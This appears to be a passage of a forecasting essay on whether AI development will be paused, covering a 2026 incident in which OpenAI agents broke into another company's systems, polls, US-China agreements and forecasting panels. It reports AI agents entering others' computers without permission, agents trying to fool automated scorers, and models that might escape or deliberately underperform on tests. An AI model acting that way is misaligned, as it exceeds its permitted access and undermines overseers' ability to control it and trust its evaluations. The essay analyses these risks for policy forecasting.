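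The break-in fits most of Birkland's definition. It was sudden and unusual, and it suggested greater harm to come, although it did little damage itself. Officials and the public also learned of it at about the same time. As early as 22 July, *Researchers and policymakers worry about AI models breaking containment* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported calls for regulation and for different ways of testing frontier models. Many of the most alarming details came out only in late August.

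Companies reacted first. OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run. Amodei wrote that every frontier company should act as if the incident had happened to it, and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* says that the mood among AI researchers also changed, and that the break-in and similar incidents had made a pause or slowdown "pretty likely".

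In September, senators from both parties separately demanded information about the break-in, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026). One of them was Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a Senate subcommittee on homeland security. His subcommittee held a hearing on 30 September, which OpenAI's Sam Altman declined to attend. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that senators disagreed about whether slowing AI would hand China the lead.

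The day before the hearing, a legal advocacy group sued OpenAI over the break-in, and the White House and six companies signed their voluntary accord. California sued in November. By then the Federal Trade Commission was also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, but over consumer protection more broadly.

By early December, Congress had passed no law limiting frontier training, and no government had ordered a halt to it. In the five months of data, the break-in led at least one company to pause some of its training, but it did not lead to the kind of field-wide slowdown in the table.

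One reason may be that people blamed OpenAI more than the pace of AI. Hawley called the decisions of OpenAI's leaders "reckless", and at the hearing he proposed that companies pay for the damage their systems cause. The advocacy group wants a judge to forbid OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's computers without permission. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, called for an investigation to prepare for regulation. These are reasonable responses to a break-in, but a company could comply with all of them without slowing its training.

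Forecasters should ask what people will blame for an incident, as well as whether they will blame AI at all. If better security could solve the problem, there is little reason to slow down. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Their view strengthens the case for slowing down, but few politicians had adopted it by December.

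A policy window might also close before a thorough diagnosis is finished. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, wants independent investigators to find out whether particular training runs caused such behaviour. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

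Still, it is too early to conclude that the break-in will never lead to a law. A forecaster might guess from the Exxon Valdez case that half of the laws that follow such events take longer than 17 months. If that is right and the hazard rate is constant, only about 18% of these laws would pass within five months. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance in July that the break-in would eventually lead to a federal law should have lowered it only to about 8% by December.

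### The break-in or faster progress

The break-in and faster AI progress are Amodei's two reasons for wanting to slow down. Forecasters need to separate their effects, because progress will probably continue even if nothing like the break-in happens again.

The break-in could not have caused President Trump's executive order on advanced AI or the export controls on Anthropic's models, because both came in June, before the break-in. In November, after the break-in, Anthropic postponed its next pretraining run, but Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision.

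The content of a response can also suggest what triggered it. OpenAI's August measures restricted agents that could run code or reach the internet, as one would expect after a break-in. Amodei's proposed speed limit on recursive self-improvement responds more directly to faster progress. Other cases are mixed. Kapko (2026), in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach*, notes that Hawley used recent warnings about AI's threat to humanity to support an inquiry into a single hack.

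The two causes often reinforce each other, in which case no single number describes the effect of either. Suppose a leading company's chance of postponing a large training run within six months is 5% with neither cause, 15% with faster progress alone, 25% with the break-in alone and 50% with both. The break-in adds 20 percentage points if it is counted first and 35 if it is counted second. One fair way to divide the total increase of 45 points is to average over the two orders, which gives 27.5 points to the break-in and 17.5 to faster progress.

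These invented figures illustrate a real problem. A forecaster who estimates each effect from the autumn of 2026, when both causes were present, would get 35 points for the break-in and 25 for progress. These add up to 60 points, but the two causes together raised the chance by only 45.

### What the polls measure

The most recent large poll on the pace of AI comes from AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% of adults in that poll thought AI in the United States was developing too quickly. Earlier in the year, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported 63%, and YouGov (2026) found 71% in May. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports a similar result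 from January for the *use* of AI.

The best-known polls from 2023 were about a pause itself. On 3 April, YouGov (2023) told respondents that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed the Future of Life Institute's letter, then asked whether they would support "a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development". Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) used wording that gave both sides of the argument.

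| Poll | Dates | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 3 April 2023 | 20,810 US adults | Six-month pause on some AI development | 69% support, 13% oppose |
| Rethink Priorities | 2023 | 2,444 US adults | Temporary pause on some AI research | 51% support, 25% oppose |
| Fox News | January 2026 | Registered voters | Pace of AI use | About 60% too fast, 6% too slow |
| Pew Research Center | 17–23 February 2026 | US adults | Pace of AI progress | 63% too fast, 2% too slow |
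| YouGov | 9–11 May 2026 | US adults | Pace of AI progress | 71% too fast, 2% too slow |
| AP-NORC, in Labow | 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too fast, 8% too slow |

The 69% and 64% in the table measure different opinions, so they don't show a fall in support for a pause. Someone can think that AI is developing too fast and still oppose stopping it, perhaps because they would prefer better rules for schools and employers.

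Wording matters even when polls cover the same subject. YouGov's first question mentioned a thousand supporters of the pause and no opponents. YouGov then tried three versions that gave no background, the supporters' view, or both sides, and support ranged from 58% to 61%. AI Impacts, which collected these polls, warns that some of the organizations behind such surveys advocate caution or may have their own agendas.

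The polls show no sign that the break-in alarmed the general public. Almost the same share of people thought AI was moving too fast in February and September. The two pollsters offered different answer options, and 16% of Pew's respondents in February were not sure, but excluding them would raise the February figure and so would not reveal an increase. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) cites polls from 2023 and 2025 as evidence that people increasingly fear losing control of AI. Concern was widespread in both years, but the polls used different questions, so they can't show that it rose.

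The parties may be moving apart, however. In YouGov's poll of 29 May to 1 June, 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. AP-NORC's figures in September were 76% and 54%. Part of the change could come from different wording, and part from Trump's opposition to a slowdown, which he worries would benefit China. A 22-point gap would make it harder to find 60 votes in the Senate than a five-point gap.

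### Why majority support rarely becomes law

Majorities often fail to get the policies they want. In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published a study of 1,779 proposed policy changes. When a narrow majority of Americans favoured a change, the government adopted it within four years about 30% of the time. With 80% support, that rose to about 43%. These proposals were specific enough to describe in a poll question, whereas a wish for AI to move more slowly doesn't specify a policy.

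AI has also been a low priority for most people. People can agree with a pollster without caring much about the issue, and politicians care more about the issues that decide votes. In 2023, very few Americans named AI when Gallup asked for the country's most important problem. It has since become more prominent in campaigns, but often because of data centres. A truck driver quoted in Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) said his main worry was losing his job. A law that protected drivers or limited data centres' electricity use might satisfy many such voters without delaying TED-AI.

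Vague questions hide these differences. About eight in ten respondents to the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but a supporter of voluntary audits and a supporter of a ten-year ban could both agree with that. Poll results also differ on which age groups worry most. In September, people under 30 expressed more concern than people over 60, while YouGov had found in the spring that younger adults were slightly more comfortable with the pace. Some of these opinions are probably weakly held.

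Voters also disagree about who should act. In an earlier Fox News poll, eight in ten wanted careful development, but when asked who should oversee it, they split almost evenly between the technology industry, state governments and Congress. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, so a politician who blocks a bill may lose few votes to the other party.

Opponents of regulation are better organized and know what they want. In August 2025, technology investors and executives launched a political fund called Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. OpenAI's Greg Brockman, one of its backers, was proposing limits on AI capabilities by November 2026. If more of the industry comes to support regulation, the third probability should rise, even if the polls stay the same.

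Forecasters can learn more from questions about voters' priorities than from another poll showing that people think AI is moving too fast. Useful signs include the share of voters who name AI as their most important issue and whether candidates lose votes for opposing restrictions.

### Evaluations or mass pressure

Pause advocates disagree about whether making the public angrier would help. In 2023, an anonymous researcher at a major AI lab argued for a conditional pause, in which a company would have to stop increasing its models' capabilities once tests showed the models were too dangerous. One possible rule was to stop when a model could complete 10 of 12 tasks related to surviving and copying itself without human help. Work would resume when the company had good evidence that it could prevent the harm.

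The researcher preferred this to an immediate ban on models more powerful than GPT-4, because researchers would have stronger models to study during the pause and better evidence of danger would make people willing to pause for longer. The researcher also expected wider support, since most people can accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system, and companies would not have to stop anything they were already doing.

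The researcher also opposed, with less confidence, campaigns to build mass public pressure, and expected most of them to reach too few people. A successful campaign would get more done, which the researcher considered a huge advantage, but it could convey only about five words, so the public would probably demand an unconditional pause. Companies would then focus on safety work that looked good, and governments might do the AI equivalent of banning plastic straws. The issue could also become so controversial that legislators could no longer agree on anything. The researcher thought it would be better to persuade AI researchers and policymakers directly.

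*RSPs are pauses done right*, by a researcher at Anthropic, welcomed the public support that pause campaigns were building but made the related criticism that the campaigns lacked a coherent policy. RSPs are responsible scaling policies, in which a company promises safeguards that depend on what its models can do.

Advocates of an immediate pause replied that treaties take years to negotiate, so campaigners could not wait for a test to show that a model was dangerous. They also argued that nobody had clearly defined "too dangerous", so a ban on very large models was the safer choice until a regulator existed. The anonymous researcher answered that "more powerful than GPT-4" was also a definition of "too dangerous", and not obviously a better one.

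A third reply was that tests might come too late. If only a small improvement separates a useful assistant from an AI that can run a company, a model might make that jump before anyone could react. Supporters of this view wanted a large safety margin, and some suspected that any adequate margin would already have required a pause in 2023. They also doubted that governments would do anything ambitious without public pressure. The anonymous researcher replied that the public deserved no more trust than institutions, and cited the British government's new AI taskforce as a sign that officials were already acting.

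Events since then support parts of both arguments. The anonymous researcher thought the chance that a model would escape or deliberately fail its tests before it could pass 10 of the 12 tasks was negligible. The break-in is consistent with this, because OpenAI's agents could almost certainly have done tasks of that difficulty by July 2026. But no law required a pause when models reached that level, so the political half of the plan had not worked. Agents that try to fool an automated scorer also make it riskier to rely on test results.

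Companies slowed some of their work in 2026 while public opinion barely moved. This fits the anonymous researcher's preference for persuading a few influential people. Advocates of public pressure can fairly reply that the pauses were short and that nothing binding followed. The growing gap between the parties is the kind of controversy the researcher feared, although the president's position may explain it better than any campaign.

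The leading company could choose a conditional pause without government involvement. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause", in which the leading lab uses its lead over its rivals to do safety work at the most useful moment. This pause would probably last only a few months. According to *We're Not Ready*, a full programme of pauses separated by small increases in scale could plausibly last for decades.

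The choice of trigger also affects when a forecaster should expect a pause. If tests trigger it, its date depends on AI capabilities, so if the no-pacing forecast moves a year earlier, the expected pause should move about a year earlier too. The date of a pause that depends on Congress responding to public anger isn't tied to capabilities in this way. Faster progress might cause more incidents, but it would also leave legislators less time to act on them.

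## Agreements with China and other rivals

The United States, like a company that pauses alone, can pause only for about as long as its lead lasts, unless its rivals pause too. China is by far the closest rival, so the American lead over China limits how much delay forecasters can expect from anything Congress, the president or American companies do.

### The American lead

According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the AI Futures Project assumes an American lead over China of four to eight months. Epoch AI calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

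Estimates like Epoch AI's are based on when American models first reached the best Chinese model's current score. Comparing today's scores gives a very different impression. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3% in October, the lowest on record. Suppose the best American model scores 97 on a test and the best Chinese model scores 94. The gap in scores is about 3%, but if American models first scored 94 nine months ago, the lag is nine months.

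Companies' own comparisons are less reliable. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model in July and described it as comparable to the best American models. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* (Froman and McGuire, 2026), an interview published by the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire calls Kimi K3 probably the most capable Chinese model. But he responds to Moonshot's claim by citing a joint assessment by the American and British governments.

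Independent tests have problems too. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett and Scher (2025) point out that a developer might deliberately make its model underperform, and that nobody knows how to establish the upper limit of what a model can do. (This is Peter Barnett, not the Matthew Barnett who forecast an indefinite pause.) They also propose counting chips, including smuggled ones, and estimating how likely Chinese developers are to steal the weights of American models.

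The American lead in chips seems much longer than the lead in models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He was defending American export controls, so he had a reason to exaggerate. But if he is roughly right, Chinese developers must be keeping up partly by learning from American ones, and they would have less to learn if the Americans stopped developing new models.

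### When racing is the best reply

The usual objection to a moratorium is that each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. Roussel and colleagues test this with a model in which two states each choose to race towards superintelligence or pause. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but a state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of what it has built, which would harm both states equally.

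The table uses their formulas to calculate one state's average payoffs in a winner-takes-all race between two equally capable states. A state gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if its rival does, and −C if either loses control. At the lower of their two settings for technological uncertainty, a state that races while the other pauses wins 82% of the time.

| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | It races, rival pauses | It pauses, rival races | Both race | Best reply |
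|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.28 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.31 | −0.18 | Do the same as the rival |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.04 | −1.08 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

In the first row, both states race although both would prefer a joint pause. Once C passes about 1.6, a state does better to pause if its rival pauses, and above about 8.9 it does better to pause even if its rival races. Between those values, both racing and both pausing are stable, so the outcome depends on whether each state trusts the other to pause. Verification would help most in this range, because a state that can see its rival pausing has no reason to race.

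If one state leads by enough to win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, it prefers to pause once C exceeds about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The weaker state will not join until C exceeds about 3.6, because racing is its best chance of winning. A large American lead might therefore make the United States more likely to pause and China less likely to.

The model's most questionable assumption is that delay carries no penalty. When both states pause, one of them still gets superintelligence, without risk. If delay halved the value of a joint pause, C would have to reach about 3.6 instead of 1.6 before two equal states would stick to one. The result also depends on the 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. With a 5% risk, the lower threshold rises to about 2.9. Other changes favour a pause. If the loser still gets 30% of the prize, or if the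 outcome of the race is twice as uncertain, the threshold falls to about 0.8.

Each state in the model also chooses only once, acts as a single person and faces no elections. Roussel and colleagues expect that adding more countries would make a moratorium harder. They argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, which would raise C. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a moratorium, but their formulas are just as useful to a sceptic who thinks governments see C as low.

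### How an agreement runs out of time

Roussel and colleagues leave out cheating, which is Gan's main subject. Gan, an economist, models a leader and a follower in the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and TED-AI. At full speed, the leader gets from the first to the second in 18 months.

In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, or copying what the leader has already discovered. If the leader halts, diffusion slows as the follower catches up, because there is less left to copy. Gan assumes that a follower starting six months behind needs 12 months to draw level. Both numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgement, and in the model they imply that 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion. Because the 12 months is an assumption, it is not independent evidence that an American pause could last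 a year.

A leader that slows down can keep its lead for longer than one that stops completely. In this model, the follower never overtakes the leader as long as the leader moves at least as fast as the follower's own research, which is about 13% of the leader's full speed.

If both countries pause, the gap between their models stays the same, but Gan assumes that their computing power keeps doubling every six months. A follower that started cheating a year into the pause would have more chips than at the beginning and would catch up in 8.6 months. If it started after two years, it would catch up in 5.7 months.

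Inspectors must therefore discover a secret advance early enough for the leader to restart before the follower catches up. A one-year deadline for detecting violations can be too long. If the follower started cheating at month 12 and inspectors noticed ten months later, they would have met the deadline, but the follower would already be ahead.

Gan then asks how much the two governments would spend on monitoring. Cooperation is worth 2.5 to each of them, an open race 1.0 and successful cheating 3.2. A government that gets caught ends up in the race, so cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught reaches (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. As the follower's catch-up time shrinks, inspectors have less time to reach that chance of detection and need more resources. Neither government will spend more than the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. In the main example, the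 required spending reaches this limit after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months.

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
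| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader expects 55% of the control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| The follower's own research runs at 27% of the leader's speed | 8.0 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worthwhile |
| The period before TED-AI takes 36 months at full speed | 19.1 |

The follower's research speed may be the weakest of these inputs. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so a follower at 13% of the leader's speed has only 1.7% of its computing power. Chinese developers probably have more than that. If they had about 7%, their own research would run at 27% of the leader's speed, and the agreement would last eight months.

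A 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a government that simply compares average payoffs, but it also means that cheating succeeds 68% of the time, which few security officials would accept. Raising the chance of detection to 90% would take six times as much monitoring at the start, more than three times what either government would pay for.

Other assumptions make the agreement look more fragile than it might be. Gan assumes that the leader has lost its position once the follower catches up during the halt. Yet if the follower cheated throughout a 36-month pause, the leader would still reach TED-AI first, at month 39.6, because it does research much faster once it restarts. Cheating is decisive only if the follower could benefit from a temporary lead, for example by using it in a conflict. Gan admits that some of the payoffs are not based on evidence, so 18.9 months is not a prediction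 of how long a treaty would last. But the result suggests that a five-year pause, like the one in the AI Futures Project's "AI 2040: Plan A" scenario, would need cheaper monitoring or a limit on new chips.

The same growth in computing power shortens the delay a pause causes. After a 36-month pause, the leader needs only 3.6 months to finish work that would otherwise have taken 18, so TED-AI arrives 21.6 months late. The delay would be longer if companies bought fewer chips during the pause, which Gan's model does not account for.

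### What a short pause and a long moratorium need

MIRI wants a worldwide halt because it thinks advanced AI will probably cause human extinction if development continues as it is. Barnett and Scher distinguish a short pause of months to years from a moratorium that might last decades or centuries.

If the American lead is large enough, they think a short pause could begin in the United States alone and lead to negotiations, as Lifland also proposed. If the lead is small, China would have to stop at the same time. Either way, governments would need to decide which activities to ban, find the large clusters of AI chips, and agree on what happens after a violation. They would also have to protect model weights and unpublished training methods from theft.

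Inspectors could visit data centres, measure their power use, or limit the connections between chips so that nobody could combine them for a large training run. More intrusive checks would follow if the first ones raised suspicion. Chips inside military facilities are a serious problem, since neither country will want foreign inspectors there. Security measures that keep spies out may also prevent a rival from confirming that work has stopped.

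A long moratorium would need to cover every country and survive changes of government better than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which the United States left after three years. As algorithms improve, dangerous training will need fewer chips, so inspectors would have to monitor a growing amount of ordinary hardware. Governments might have to dismantle part of the chip supply chain to keep a country that broke the agreement from catching up quickly. They would need to choose which uses of AI to allow, share the benefits, and prevent whoever controls the chips from abusing that power. Barnett and Scher would lift the moratorium only when people had good reason to be confident that development could resume without catastrophe.

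They would leave much of this to be worked out during the short pause. That is reasonable for planners, but it gives forecasters a reason to estimate the two stages separately. Governments could start a short pause with rough information about the largest data centres, but a ten-year moratorium depends on institutions and technology that do not yet exist. Gan's results suggest that the first agreement might break down before anyone had built them.

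### What the United States and China have agreed

The US and Chinese presidents met three times between May and November 2026. Before the September meeting, an analyst expected negotiators to seek agreement on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*.

The September summit in Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But the US and Chinese governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The two sides also agreed to speed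 up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The countries are to use the direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

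At their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi also called for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety, while Trump opposed global regulation. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries.

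None of these agreements limits training or provides for inspections. The incident channel could still help a later pause, because it might shorten the time the leader needs to restart. In Gan's main example, each month of that time shortens the agreement by about four months. The channel would do little to reveal secret training, because a cheating government would not report its own violation.

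Xi's support for coordination is weak evidence that China would accept a pause. He risks little by voicing support while Trump refuses, and China has an interest in slowing the United States because it is behind. Amodei welcomed the incident channel but wants the United States to keep its export controls. Those controls protect the American lead and slow the growth of China's computing power, which limits what it could do if it cheated. They could also antagonize China and encourage it to build its own chip industry, which would make an agreement harder to reach and to verify.

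### Indicators to watch

A forecaster should ask how much more likely a development would be if the two countries were heading for a joint limit on training than if they were not. For illustration, suppose the chance of such a limit by the end of 2028 is 3%. If another friendly summit statement has a 90% chance of appearing when a limit is coming and a 70% chance when it is not, seeing one raises the estimate only to 3.8%. If an agreed definition of a frontier model has a 60% chance in the first case and 15% in the second, seeing one raises the estimate to 11%.

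| Indicator | How to change the estimate |
|---|---|
| Chinese models' lag, in months | If it shrinks, shorten any American-only pause by at least as much |
| China's computing power | If it grows faster than America's, shorten both an American-only pause and a joint one |
| Security at American labs | If less knowledge leaks out, lengthen both; halving diffusion adds 2.9 months to the follower's catch-up time in Gan's model |
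| Use of the incident channel | If either side reports a real incident promptly, raise the chance of a joint pause slightly |
| A shared definition or training threshold | Raise the chance of a joint pause substantially |
| Declared chip stocks or trial inspections | Raise the chance of a joint pause the most, and its expected length too |
| What leaders say about losing control of AI | If both governments begin to describe it as worse than losing the race, raise the chance of a joint pause; discount statements that cost nothing |

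Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. A forecaster should raise the estimate noticeably if they announce a working group on counting chips, and hardly at all if they announce only another round of dialogue.

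## Getting probabilities from panels and markets, and how past ones scored

Breaking a pause into steps helps only if someone can give each step a sensible probability. Forecasters get these probabilities mainly from panels, surveys and markets. By late 2026, enough older forecasts about AI policy had reached their deadlines to give some idea of how far to trust the newer ones.

### The Swift Centre panel

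Macroscopic Ventures, a grantmaker, commissioned the Swift Centre to ask eight forecasters how likely pacing was to delay TED-AI by at least 1, 6, 12 and 24 months. They answered once for pacing mandated by the US government and once for deliberate pacing of any kind, including voluntary measures. Oscar, who published the results in December, gives a pooled chance of 19% that deliberate pacing of any kind will delay TED-AI by a year or more.

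Interpolating between the four thresholds, Oscar gets a median delay of about 4 months and a mean of about 8. The mean is higher because unlikely long delays add a lot to it. If the 81% of cases with delays under a year average 4 months, they contribute 0.81 × 4 = 3.2 months to the mean. The other 4.8 months must come from the 19% with longer delays, which would have to average about 25 months. No question went beyond 24 months, so the mean depends heavily on how Oscar treated delays longer than that.

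The forecasters disagreed about whether the government would cause even one month of delay. Four gave this a 25% to 30% chance, and the other four gave it 55% to 70%. The midpoints of the two ranges average 45%, but no forecaster gave a probability between 30% and 55%. With only eight forecasters, moving one from the lower group to the upper one would raise that average by more than four points.

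The lower camp tended to expect TED-AI sooner, which would leave the government less time to act. A reader confident that TED-AI will arrive in 2027 should therefore start near 27%, and one who expects it in the late 2030s should start above 60%. The average suits only a reader undecided between those dates.

The answers varied even more, from 17% to 80%, on whether a one-year delay would become a two-year one. Much of this disagreement was about China. Someone who thinks China would catch up within a year and a deal is unlikely will expect the United States to speed up again before the second year ends. The forecasters also noted that a voluntary slowdown gets harder to arrange as more companies have to join it, so a long delay probably needs government action, which an AI-caused catastrophe would make more likely. They thought state governments were more likely than the federal government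 to attempt pacing but less able to cause a major delay.

Averaging conditional probabilities can also give the wrong answer. Suppose one forecaster gives a one-year delay a 30% chance and thinks it would then have an 80% chance of reaching two years, while another gives 8% and 17%. Their chances of a two-year delay are 24% and 1.4%, which average 12.7%. But multiplying the average chance of a one-year delay (19%) by the average conditional probability (48.5%) gives only 9.2%. The result is too low because the forecaster who thinks a one-year delay is more likely also thinks it is more likely to last. Calculating each forecaster's chance of a two-year delay before averaging avoids this error.

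Oscar treats the panel as one important input but would not defer to it completely. He wonders whether the forecasters underrated the chance that a short pause would give people time to organize a longer one. This would matter most for the forecasters who gave low answers about a second year, since they may have assumed that political will for a pause can only decline.

### Choosing questions by how much their answers would change

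Forecasters could ask a panel hundreds of questions about a pause, but most of the answers would barely affect the final estimate. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, tested a way to find the useful questions.

An interviewer asks an expert for the probability of some final outcome. The expert then suggests events that have at least a 10% chance of happening by an earlier date and would change that probability a lot. The expert chooses one and gives a new probability for the final outcome, assuming the event has happened. Repeating this for later dates produces a conditional tree, in which each event leads to the next and finally to the outcome. Question writers turn the events into forecasting questions, and other forecasters estimate how likely each event is and how much it would change their own probability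 for the final outcome.

A question's value of information is the average change it would cause, weighted by how likely each answer is. McCaslin and colleagues measure the change with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If a forecaster's probability moves from *q* to *p*, the divergence is:

p × log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) × log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

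For example, suppose a forecaster accepts the panel's 19% chance of a one-year delay and sees a 10% chance that Congress will pass a law by the end of 2027 that lets a regulator stop frontier training. A forecaster who would raise the chance of a delay to 55% if the law passed must lower it to 15% if the law did not pass, because 0.10 × 55% + 0.90 × 15% = 19%.

The divergence is 0.462 bits if the law passes and 0.008 bits if it does not. The value of information is therefore 0.10 × 0.462 + 0.90 × 0.008, or about 0.053 bits. Learning the final outcome would be worth 0.701 bits, so learning the answer to this question would remove about 7.6% of the forecaster's uncertainty. The table compares this question with two others, whose probabilities are also invented.

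| Question, to the end of 2027 | Chance of yes | Chance of a one-year delay if yes | If no | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will Congress let a regulator stop frontier training? | 10% | 55% | 15% | 7.6% |
| Will an AI accident kill more than 1,000 people? | 1% | 80% | 18.4% | 1.8% |
| Will the US and China issue another joint statement on AI safety? | 80% | 20% | 15% | 0.3% |

The accident would change the forecast the most, but it is so unlikely that asking about it is less useful than asking about the law. A joint statement is likely but would hardly change the forecast.

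McCaslin and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters and wrote 75 questions to help forecast whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They compared some of these with popular questions from forecasting platforms. Among questions resolving by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The most informative question in the comparison, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffectual response, reduced the raters' uncertainty by 6.34%. A platform question about compute restrictions reduced it by only 0.13%.

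That low score is weak evidence about a pause. The raters were eight superforecasters relatively sceptical about extinction, and they gave some of their answers in under a minute. A limit on computing could also delay TED-AI by several years without changing anyone's forecast for 2100. To learn about delay, a forecaster would have to repeat the exercise with delay as the final outcome.

The same study also scores questions by how much the answer should narrow a disagreement between two people. For the Swift panel, a question about how far Chinese models will trail American ones at the end of 2027 would probably score well, because the forecasters' views about China explain much of their disagreement over long delays.

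### Policy questions in a larger survey

The institute also runs LEAP, a monthly survey that tracks the beliefs of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public, as described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June. The median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50% by 2030.

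Those who expected an early restriction cited Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model, which they took as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also cited powers under the European Union's AI Act that would take effect in August. Others thought that voluntary restraint by companies would make government action unnecessary, and that governments usually regulate how people use a product instead of stopping its release.

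Two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This did not count because the models had already been released. Anthropic had made Fable 5 public three days before the suspension, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is harder to classify, because the government limited its release in advance, but only by request. If that limit counts, an event to which the median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028 happened just over two weeks after the survey closed.

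These figures are much higher than the Swift panel's 19%, but a restriction on one release can last only a few days and leave all training untouched. The two panels probably also disagree about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected AI to beat top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation around 2050, assuming it happens this century. People with such long timelines are forecasting the politics of 2030 on the assumption that AI will still be fairly weak.

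LEAP can also help with the first step in forecasting a slowdown caused by an incident. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. If such an event happens, experts thought it had a one-in-four chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying these gives roughly a 15% chance by 2031, or 3% to 4% a year.

The survey has no question about what governments would do after such an event, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* includes a related one. More than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would make AI governance more coherent, and only 9% expected minimal consequences. They were divided on anti-AI protests, with 44% expecting more coherence and 35% little effect. More coherent governance would not necessarily slow AI development,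 though, because governments could respond to an accident by agreeing on a common testing standard that every company already meets.

Some of LEAP's questions have another problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025), a critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects to a question that asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would choose each scenario in December 2030. The critic doubts that anyone can work out a respondent's probabilities from the answers. The objection seems right, because someone who is 70% sure of a scenario might expect nearly all of the panel to agree once the outcome is known. The same problem could arise if question writers use judges' opinions to settle a question about delay.

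### How the 2023 workshop's forecasts stand

*AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* (Aldred, 2023) reports the median answers from a two-day workshop on AI policy that Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute held in spring 2023. About 20 professional forecasters and subject experts took part, but only five or six answered a typical question, and Aldred warned readers not to treat the figures as fully authoritative. The table shows how some of the forecasts stood in early December 2026.

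| Forecast | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
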